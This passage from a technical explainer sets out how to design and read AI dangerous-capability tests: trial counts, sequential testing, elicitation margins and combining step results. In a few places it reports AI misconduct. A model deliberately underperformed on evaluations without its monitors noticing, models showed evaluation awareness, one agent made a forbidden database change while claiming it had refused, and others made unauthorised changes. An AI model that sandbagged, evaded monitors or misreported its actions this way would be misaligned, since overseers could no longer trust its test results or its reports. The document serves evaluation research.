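| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5,296 |

Excluding a success rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials, but reducing the error rate to one-tenth of its value takes fewer than twice as many. A test therefore gets long mainly when it has to exclude a low success rate, and using a stricter error rate because a miss could be catastrophic adds relatively few trials.

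The clean-trial counts are also minimums. A model with a true success rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of no successes in 59 trials, so a 59-trial test with a 5% cut-off often fails to clear a model well below the cut-off. Planning for 93 trials and allowing one success raises the chance of clearing that model to 76%. The evaluator has to choose between these plans in advance, because extending a 59-trial test to 93 after seeing one success raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a true success rate of 5% to about 7.5%.

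Evaluators rarely run long tasks close to 59 times. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a full simulated attack on a practice network in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while no model from before 2026 had completed it. The paper proposes treating any full completion as a sign of a new level of capability, because a boundary at zero is harder to dispute than one at a chosen rate. But a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts scores zero in 35% of ten-attempt tests, and ten failures only bound the success rate below 26%. A boundary at zero therefore needs a stated number of attempts. The paper makes a similar point about computing power, noting that a threshold that doesn't limit it is more permissive for anyone who uses more.

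### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An evaluator who fixes the number of trials in advance keeps testing even after the result is obvious. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, avoids this by having the evaluator decide after every trial whether to accept one hypothesis, accept the other, or continue testing.

Suppose the dangerous hypothesis is a success rate of 10% and the safe one is 2%, with a 5% chance of each error. After each trial, the evaluator updates the ratio of the results' probability under the 10% rate to their probability under the 2% rate. The ratio starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and a failure multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. The evaluator rules the capability in when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and rules it out when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, or about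 0.053.

| Results so far | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 successes, 0 failures | 25 | Ruled in |
| 3 successes, 22 failures | 19.2 | Ruled in |
| 0 successes, 34 failures | 0.055 | Continue |
| 0 successes, 35 failures | 0.051 | Ruled out |
| 1 success, 53 failures | 0.055 | Continue |
| 1 success, 54 failures | 0.050 | Ruled out |

Under the SPRT, two straight successes are enough to rule the capability in, and 35 straight failures are enough to rule it out. Each success along the way adds about 19 to the number of failures needed. In the earlier table, only 29 straight failures are needed to exclude a 10% success rate, but that test can rule the capability out at only one point. The SPRT can also rule it out later, after one or more successes, so it requires more failures in each case to keep the total chance of wrongly ruling it out near 5%.

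A fixed test with the same error limits takes 89 trials and rules the capability out if there are at most four successes. The SPRT takes about 55 trials on average for a model with a true rate of 2%, and fewer than 40 for one at 10%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The reduction can be larger when a model's behaviour is more clear-cut. If a model never succeeded, the SPRT would stop after 35 trials in this example, 61% fewer than the fixed test. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 78% fewer trials in tests of whether an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, had become worse after a change. Those tests return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive".

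In the example, "ruled in" means that a rate of 10% explains the results much better than a rate of 2% does. It does not mean that the true rate is above 10%, which the three-region rule would require. A model with a true rate of 5% would be ruled in nearly half the time and ruled out otherwise. An evaluator who wants "ruled in" to mean "above 10%" can run a second SPRT alongside the first, with 10% and 30% as its hypotheses, and rule the capability in only if the second test reaches its upper limit.

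The test also needs a maximum number of trials. If the ratio is still between the limits at that point, the verdict is "cannot rule out". Stopping there does not raise either error rate, since the evaluator makes no definite claim.

Many testers use earlier results to decide which task to run next and when to stop. If they also run an ordinary significance test after every result, they will eventually find a "significant" effect even if none exists. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy based on betting. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets that the system will do badly on a group of inputs. If the system meets its target on every sizeable group, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. An auditor who reaches 20 can therefore conclude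 that the system misses its target on some sizeable group, however they chose the cases.

Zhou and colleagues pair this with a second bet, against the claim that the auditor's own strategy will find a weak spot. If the auditor wins the second bet, the system passes the audit. The result is inconclusive until the auditor wins one of the two bets. Some audits reached a conclusion in as few as 20 observations. The statistics allow the auditor to change approach partway through, but they don't correct for a poor search, so a pass shows that the system has no weak spot anywhere only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find one that existed.

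### Published negatives that are too small

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, 20 straight failures cannot support a claim that the success rate is below 5%, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 20 trials 36% of the time.

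The published evidence therefore supported only "cannot rule out", though readers may have understood "ruled out". To avoid this, a developer can work out before testing starts which success rate the policy claim implies and how many trials are needed to rule that rate out.

### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean result should shift an evaluator's belief. The paper mainly covers benchmarks of harmful requests, where a "success" is a harmful output, but the arithmetic applies to any repeated test. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is dangerous, given a fixed testing budget.

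Suppose the dangerous hypothesis is that 0.1% of prompts produce harm, and the acceptable one is half that, 0.05%. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

The evaluator multiplies the earlier odds of the dangerous hypothesis by the likelihood ratio. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the test, a ratio of about 0.75 lowers the dangerous one's probability from 50% to 43%. If the harm rates being compared are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result gives a ratio of about 0.07 and lowers the probability from 50% to about 7%. A clean result is informative only when harm would have been common enough to appear in the test.

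Kaur then calculates how many clean trials it takes to reduce the odds by a given factor:

| Harm rate if dangerous | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of danger falls to about 1% in the last column. That is the cut-off for choosing between two actions when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

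With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds once the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that where a chemical or biological danger might be that rare, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare, since nobody has good measurements.

The exact boundary depends on Kaur's assumptions. If the acceptable hypothesis is that the model never produces harm, the ratio for 520 clean prompts at 0.1% is 0.59 instead of 0.77, and the boundary falls by half. A developer that could run ten million trials would lower the boundary a hundredfold. In either case, the number of trials needed still grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm.

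Whether a single harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result depends on the rate being tested. If the dangerous hypothesis is a 0.1% rate of harmful outputs, one harmful output in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by 1.54, a larger shift than a clean result produces. If it is a 1% rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence, and one harmful output also favours the acceptable hypothesis, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

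### Better tests beat longer ones

The calculation also works without a fixed list of prompts. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chances that a testing procedure succeeds on a dangerous model (q₁) and on an acceptable one (q₀). Each failure then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If a team of experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. A benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1% needs about 4,400 clean prompts for the same reduction. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only two-thirds, and five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one in the first case. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative.

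This is partly why easy proxy tasks are useful. If any dangerous model would pass the proxy in at least 90% of attempts, such a model would fail two independent attempts at most 1% of the time. Two failures are then stronger evidence that a model isn't dangerous than 299 failed attempts at a task a dangerous model would pass only once in a hundred tries. The evaluator needs few trials, but has to defend the claim that a dangerous model would nearly always pass the proxy.

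To measure q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Estimating q₀ is harder because someone has to know that a model is acceptable, but an upper limit on q₀ still gives a usable lower limit on the test's value.

What counts as one trial also matters. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial begins only when someone starts again without any information from the first.

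### Eight test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight published test suites with these requirements. The harm rates are assumptions and are the same for every suite, so the results reflect only the number of prompts, not their quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to see whether models refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

Ruling out a harm rate of 1% with less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model takes 299 prompts without a harmful output, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has only 2,100. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would produce no harmful output 59% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313.

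The suites are less useful for comparing models. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting that fall ranges from 15% to 59%. A developer may therefore have enough data to say that a new model's harm rate is below 1%, but not enough to say that the model is safer than its predecessor.

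Readers often can't do these calculations themselves. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

### What a single audit misses

An evaluator can easily miss a harm in a single run even if it occurs in a sizeable share of runs, but can catch it by repeating the test a few dozen times. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured how often AI agents damage a company database while doing office tasks. In one task, the agent has to stop before making a change that needs a committee's approval. Claude Opus 4.6 made unauthorised changes in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor who ran the task once would have had an 84% chance (27/32) of seeing nothing wrong.

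At that rate, an auditor needs about 18 runs for the chance of seeing no damage to fall below 5%. The 95% interval for the damage rate runs from 5.3% to 32.8%, so the auditor might need as few as 8 runs or as many as 56.

Across nine models, no combination of model and task caused damage every time. Among the 13 combinations in the development set that did cause damage, a single run missed it 80% of the time on average. In the set of models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but Khurdi did not treat this as confirmation because it came from only five combinations and the plan required at least eight. The Opus result was also exploratory. Because Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage in some runs and not others, the figures do not measure how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

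The study concerns mistakes by agents, not dangerous capabilities, but one failed attempt at a dangerous task is equally weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. The study also shows how miscounting outcomes can make a sound calculation give the wrong result. Khurdi compared the database before and after each run and found that one Llama model had made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused. A grader who read only the transcripts would have recorded those 12 runs as safe.

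Repeating a prompt matters even in simple question-and-answer tests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B got the same safety label as the majority of 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and that using three responses raised this to 95%. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. That may be enough to find a model's usual behaviour, but a model that complies with a dangerous request once in 20 attempts still has a "safe" majority. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) still found failures with the randomness setting at zero, so removing randomness from a model's answers does not solve the problem.

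### When trials are not independent

All these counts assume that trials are independent and equally likely to succeed. Khurdi came close to meeting this assumption by giving every run a fresh copy of the database. In many tests, trials share a source of failure, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred independent trials would.

Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 299 prompts with no successes count as about 157 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If results within each group were identical, 300 such prompts would count as only 30, with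 a bound of 9.5%. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and recommends modeling the grouping directly.

The claim can also change depending on whether the unit is a prompt or a response. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The estimated share of prompts that can produce a harmful response is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the share of those that are harmful is unknown. The report does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate it.

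Repeating one task many times tests a narrower capability than trying many tasks. If a model fails 300 attempts to break into one practice network, the evaluator can bound its success rate on that network below 1%, but can infer little about a second network with a different weakness. If the evaluator instead makes 30 attempts on each of ten randomly chosen networks and all of them fail, the evaluator still has only ten networks to generalise from. The model could still be able to break into up to a quarter of such networks.

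A fault that affects every trial is worse, because running more trials doesn't fix it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a broken tool, an overly strict grader or deliberate underperformance would make a dangerous model fail every attempt. A dangerous model then has at least a 1% chance of a clean result, so the likelihood ratio for that result can't fall below 0.01, however many trials the evaluator runs. Running a positive control through the same set-up can expose a broken tool or a bad grader, but not necessarily a model that hides its ability.

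The trials must also come from the conditions that the verdict covers. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

### Claims that testing can settle

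Whether an evaluator can run enough trials depends largely on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a policy is concerned with a 10% chance of at least one success, and the attacker can make k independent attempts and recognise a success. To rule out that chance with a 5% error rate, the evaluator needs about 28 × k trials with no successes. That means 29 trials if the attacker gets one attempt, 2,844 if the attacker gets a hundred, and about 28 million if the attacker can automate a million.

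Testing can therefore support a "ruled out" verdict for claims about attackers with few attempts, on tasks that a computer can run and grade. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex agent run at $5 to $15. At that price, excluding a 1% success rate costs about $1,500 to $4,500, and excluding 0.1% costs $15,000 to $45,000. A large developer can easily afford either, so the number of trials required does not justify leaving the question open. The verdict still depends on elicitation and the choice of tasks.

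Trials that need human participants are much more limited in what they can rule out. If five teams all failed to produce a workable plan, that would show only that the success rate is below 45%. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, even if none of the 77 novices with AI models had completed the core tasks, the upper bound would have been 3.8%. That might be low enough if the concern is one would-be attacker, but not if it is thousands. An evaluator can do better only with a more discriminating test, such as an easier task that any successful attacker would almost certainly complete.

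For some claims, the verdict stays at "cannot rule out" however many trials the evaluator runs. One is that a model can never do something, because any finite number of failures is compatible with a small enough success rate. Another is that the success rate is below one in a million, when the evaluator is only 99% sure that the test would work on a dangerous model. A developer that needs to make such a claim has to support it with something other than more trials.

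## Allowing for ability the test did not bring out

A thousand straight failures put an upper bound of 0.3% on a model's success rate, but only with the prompts, tools and limits that the evaluator used. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete an attack on The Last Ones, a network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens could have seen a thousand failures and reported a 0.3% bound for a model that succeeds when allowed more tokens.

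The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brings out of a model and what better methods would bring out. To rule a capability out, an evaluator has to estimate how large that gap could be.

### What better elicitation adds

Evaluators usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, tracks its work and controls when it may try again. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study that put Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, at 33% on a software engineering benchmark with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that elicitation mattered much more than model version on some tasks. The GPT-4 Turbo result that Barnett and Thiergart cite rose from 5% to 100%.

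McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic recent measurements in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with token budgets far larger than those in published practice, and let the models submit new answers up to 999 times. The last column compares the share of tasks where any submission was correct with the share where the first submission was correct.

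| Benchmark | Usual budget → new budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.71× |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points | 1.11× |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points | 1.19× |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.27× |
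| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | 1.40× |

The two gains overlap because every new submission uses tokens, so an evaluator should not multiply them. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems, so 11.7 points is a difference of one or two problems per model. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance by about 25%.

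Resubmitting helps more when the model learns whether its last answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 points without it. Someone attacking a computer finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, so the figure with feedback is the better guide for cyberattacks. Someone trying to grow a virus gets feedback much more slowly.

In cybersecurity, tests with the usual token budgets miss much of what models can do. All ten models that AISI ran on its 71 short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Its example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. A 50-million-token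 run cost about $10 on average, which almost any attacker could afford. In a separate study of two simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and getting them took no particular technical skill.

Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore understate the ability of this year's model.

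A larger token budget does not always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymous model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in a hacking benchmark, yet a substantially larger budget improved its success rate only negligibly. Even when a model often runs out of tokens, evaluators have to raise the limit to learn whether it was too low.

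The gain from fine-tuning is harder to measure. McFadyen and colleagues changed only how they ran the models, so their figures exclude any gain from further training. In its July 2025 comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested versions of their models without refusals, but it found no mention of fine-tuning for the tasks in question. An attacker who stole the weights could remove the refusals and fine-tune the model for those tasks.

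### Counting refusals

An evaluator learns nothing about a model's ability from a refusal. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model, all with the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) but different safeguards. One test measures whether a model can help get around the screening of DNA orders. An early variant with the separate biological classifiers turned off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, so a tester with access only to that variant would have recorded no successes. A variant with no biological safeguards, which OpenAI has not released, scored 69.8%.

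The verdict can depend on how the evaluator counts refusals. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 50 questions and answers 3 of the other 30 correctly. Its score is 6% if refusals count as failures, 10% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 46% if they count as successes. SecureBio leaves them out, so its knowledge scores cover only the questions the model answered. OpenAI counts them as successes to get "a conservative upper bound on performance", as quoted in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*.

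OpenAI's method of counting refusals as successes suits a "ruled out" verdict because it treats every unknown in the least favourable way, as the pessimistic check in model checking does. To rule a capability in, the evaluator should count refusals as failures. Counting them as successes produces more false alarms, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. The same commentary attributes the few large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's biology scores mostly to this adjustment. Testing a version that does not refuse avoids the problem.

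### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this among the limits of its alignment tests and states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting this.

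That second result comes from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring. It does not show that the model underperforms when nobody asks it to, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. But evaluators can no longer assume they would have noticed if the model had underperformed.

OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the trend is unfavourable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz worried that the model had underperformed on biology tests. Some scores were slightly lower than before, but the worry came more from a general concern than from those scores. SecureBio's results were mixed too, with small gains on some knowledge tests and losses on others. Ordinary differences in training could produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence of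 deliberate underperformance.

A success still counts in full, since a model cannot complete a task by underperforming. Only a "ruled out" verdict is at risk, and the risk depends on how likely undetected underperformance is. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and thinks a dangerous model would have a 5% chance of deliberately failing the whole test unnoticed. The evaluator's probability of danger then cannot fall below about 1.2%, however many trials the model fails. That is six times the 0.2% at which the developer in the earlier cost example should release the model with ordinary safeguards.

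A model that fails on purpose scores zero whatever its real ability, and multiplying that score by a safety factor still gives zero. The evaluator therefore needs evidence, beyond the score itself, that the model was trying. Strong elicitation supplies some of this evidence, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends it partly as a check that nobody has altered a model to fail its evaluations. Without such evidence, the verdict should be "cannot rule out".

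### Margins in compute, months and test scores

Developers first used safety margins to allow for growth in a model's capabilities between tests. DeepMind explains that because developers cannot test constantly, they set a buffer and choose a test result that indicates the model is still that far from the capability threshold. Some measure the buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency improvements. Others measure it in months. The buffer is meant to give the developer time to prepare safeguards before a model crosses the threshold.

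Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds with a buffer, so that they flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes the buffer inadequate, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. It may also change a threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. That may be right in a given case, but a change made after the result is known needs support from evidence other than the test that raised the alert.

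An evaluator can convert a margin in months to the test's scale. AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete with a budget of 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, six months of progress multiplies the length by 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4. If the capability threshold were an eight-hour task, a six-month margin would put the cut-off at about 3.3 hours.

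The same scale shows why a margin for growth does not cover poor elicitation. Increasing the number of tokens from 2.5 million to 50 million multiplied the task length by seven, as much as 13 months of progress would at the estimated rate. The six-month margin would therefore be too small even if the developer never trained another model. An evaluator needs an allowance for abilities this model already has but the test missed, and a further allowance if the verdict also covers later models.

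The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, covers both. Companies that sign it must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account uncertainty about three things:

- the sources of risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
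- the assessment itself, for example "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- the safeguards, which someone might circumvent or disable

The clause sets no number or unit. It also applies to whether a risk is acceptable after safeguards, so only the first two items bear on whether a model has a capability. But companies must report the details of their margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. They must also update the report if, say, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do. Older policies required less. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 let the company keep its existing safeguards for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic stopped using that phrase as a working rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

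### A margin changes the verdict

Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, and the cut-off is 10%. The upper bound on its success rate is 5.8%, so the verdict under the rule from the earlier example is "ruled out". If better elicitation could triple the rate, the bound becomes about 17% and the verdict changes to "cannot rule out". The evaluator can reach the same result by dividing the cut-off by three, since 5.8% is above 3.3%.

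| Largest gain allowed for | Bound after 50 failures | Verdict | Straight failures needed to rule out 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | Ruled out | 29 |
| 1.71× | 9.9% | Ruled out | 50 |
| 3× | 17% | Cannot rule out | 89 |
| 6× | 35% | Cannot rule out | 179 |
| 20× | None below 100% | Cannot rule out | 598 |

The second row uses the gain from resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over runs with and without feedback. The fourth row uses AISI's illustration of 5% becoming 30%, and the last uses the GPT-4 Turbo result. In the Humanity's Last Exam runs with feedback, the gain was 2.03×, enough to raise the bound to 11.8% and change the verdict. These figures come from different tasks, so they indicate a range, but the evaluator cannot use them to choose a row.

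A multiplier also assumes that better elicitation raises the success rate in proportion. On The Last Ones, better elicitation raised the rate from zero. No multiplier applied to the results at 10 million tokens would have been reliable, because the models were running out of budget before they could finish. Scores for partial progress help to reveal this problem. The Last Ones has 32 milestones, and a model that gets further with each increase in budget may be close to being able to complete the attack even if it never has.

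### How much margin is enough

No margin is certain to be large enough if someone may always find a better method, so an evaluator who required certainty would never rule anything out. DeepMind concedes that there is always some way to improve a model's performance and no clear point at which to stop. It considers requiring evaluators to put in more elicitation effort, weighted by quality, than an attacker probably would, but thinks this is likely too conservative and leaves the question open. *Safety Cases* calls for a large margin because later scaffolds might make a system dangerous, but does not specify its size.

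A "ruled out" verdict covers only a stated attacker and a stated period. The margin therefore has to allow only for the ability that attacker could add within that period, beyond what the test showed, and evaluators can gather evidence about how much that is.

Evaluators can begin with the attacker's resources. The EU code requires them to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. One developer's framework has a similar rule, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits it for that but calls for more detail on the resources it assumes attackers have. Evaluators can state this assumption as a specific budget. At AISI's average cost, for example, an amateur with $1,000 could make 100 attempts of 50 million tokens each, so a test with one attempt of 2 million tokens needs a large margin, while a test that matches the amateur's budget needs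 a smaller one. Google generally expects that others may try harder than its own evaluators to bring out a capability, but it makes an exception for AI research because its own staff have every reason to get the most from a model there.

Evaluators can also raise the token budget until the score stops rising. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on this check. McFadyen and colleagues call remaining growth weak if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this rate by dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A rise from 2.0% to 2.2% would count as weak growth (0.7 points per tenfold increase), but a rise from 2% to 3% would not (3.3 points). One point is too coarse a standard for a cut-off of 1%, and measuring changes this small takes far more than 50 trials. McFadyen and colleagues also stress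 that a flat curve applies only to the scaffold that produced it.

The best evidence about improvements after release is how wrong earlier verdicts turned out to be, which the EU code calls "historical accuracy". An evaluator could retest old models each year with the newest tools and record how much their scores had risen. If the evaluator has 19 such gains and the new model is comparable to the old ones, there is a 1-in-20 chance that its gain will exceed all of them. If the evaluator uses the largest past gain as a margin, this 5% chance is added to the 5% from sampling, giving a total chance of up to 10% of wrongly ruling out a model at the cut-off. The true figure is probably higher because newer models benefit more from large budgets, so the evaluator should give recent models more weight or add something to the largest gain.

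Even a large margin can be affordable if a computer can grade the task. A twentyfold margin requires 598 straight failures, which would cost about $6,000 at $10 a run. In a trial with 77 novices and no successes, however, even a threefold margin would raise the bound from 3.8% to about 11%, too high for a 10% cut-off.

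## Combining several results into one verdict

Breaking into a power company's network or developing a weapon takes several steps, and evaluators usually test those steps separately. They may rule a model in for one step, rule it out for another and be unable to rule it out for a third. The developer still needs one verdict on the threshold. How to combine the results depends on whether an attacker needs every step or can choose among several routes.

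### Truth tables with a third value

Kleene's three-valued logic supplies the rules for combining test results about whether a model has certain abilities. "Ruled in" counts as true, "ruled out" as false, and "cannot rule out" as unknown. In the version Godefroid uses, "A and B" is true if both parts are true, false if either is false, and otherwise unknown. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.

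| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled in | Ruled in | Ruled in | Ruled in |
| Ruled in | Cannot rule out | Cannot rule out | Ruled in |
| Ruled in | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled in |
| Cannot rule out | Cannot rule out | Cannot rule out | Cannot rule out |
| Cannot rule out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Cannot rule out |
| Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

If an intruder has to find a flaw, exploit it and then move through the network undetected, an evaluator can rule out the whole attack by ruling out any one of those steps, without testing the other two. If the intruder can get in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceptive email, the evaluator has to rule out all three routes.

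Most threat models combine alternative routes with required steps. The intruder may have several ways in but must always move undetected afterwards, which gives "(flaw or password or email) and movement". Ruling out movement therefore rules out the whole threat, whatever the other test results, so it makes sense to look first for a step that all the routes share.

Any route that nobody has tested, including one that nobody has thought of, counts as "cannot rule out". An evaluator who has ruled out every route on a list must therefore assume that the list is complete to reach an overall verdict of "ruled out".

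### Five necessary steps

Suppose an attack needs five steps, and the evaluator tests each with a 5% chance of wrongly ruling it out. A model can do all five, with a success rate exactly at the cut-off for each. One mistaken result is enough to clear it. If the tests are independent, this happens with probability

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

A model well above the cut-offs would benefit from such mistakes less often, so about 23% is the maximum if the tests are independent. The maximum would be 25% if the mistakes never coincided and 5% if they always did.

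The evaluator can bring the total back to 5% by testing each step at the 1% level. Excluding a 10% success rate then takes 44 straight failures per step instead of 29, or 220 trials in all instead of 145. The evaluator can use fewer trials by choosing in advance the one step the model seems most likely to fail and testing only that. Twenty-nine straight failures are then enough, because the evaluator can no longer clear the model on whichever step happens to go badly.

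### Five alternative routes

When any one of five routes is enough to give a model the dangerous capability, each route can be tested at the 5% level without correction. The capability is ruled out only if all five tests rule out their routes. If the model can in fact use one of the routes, the test of that route wrongly rules it out at most 5% of the time, so the chance of wrongly ruling out the capability is also at most 5%.

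Clearing a harmless model is the hard part. If each test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of ruling out a route that the model can't use, five independent tests all succeed only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the verdict is "cannot rule out". To clear such a model 80% of the time, each test needs about 96% power.

Longer tests provide that power. The table assumes a model with a true success rate of 1% on each route and a cut-off of 10%.

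| Test of each route | Trials for five routes | One route ruled out | All five ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 trials, no successes allowed | 145 | 75% | 23% |
| 46 trials, one success allowed | 230 | 92% | 67% |
| 61 trials, two successes allowed | 305 | 98% | 89% |

Doubling the number of trials nearly quadruples the chance of a definite answer. Doubling is practical when a computer grades the task, but five separate trials with human volunteers will usually leave at least one route that cannot be ruled out.

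The pattern reverses for ruling a capability in. If the tests cover alternative routes, one positive result is enough, so five tests at the 5% level can wrongly rule the capability in up to 23% of the time for a model that lacks it. No correction is needed for necessary steps, because every result has to be positive. Evaluators need a correction wherever a single result can settle the verdict.

### Bonferroni and Simes

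Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include two corrections for testing several capabilities at once, Bonferroni and Simes. Both start from each step's p-value, which here is the probability that a model exactly at the cut-off would do as badly as this one or worse.

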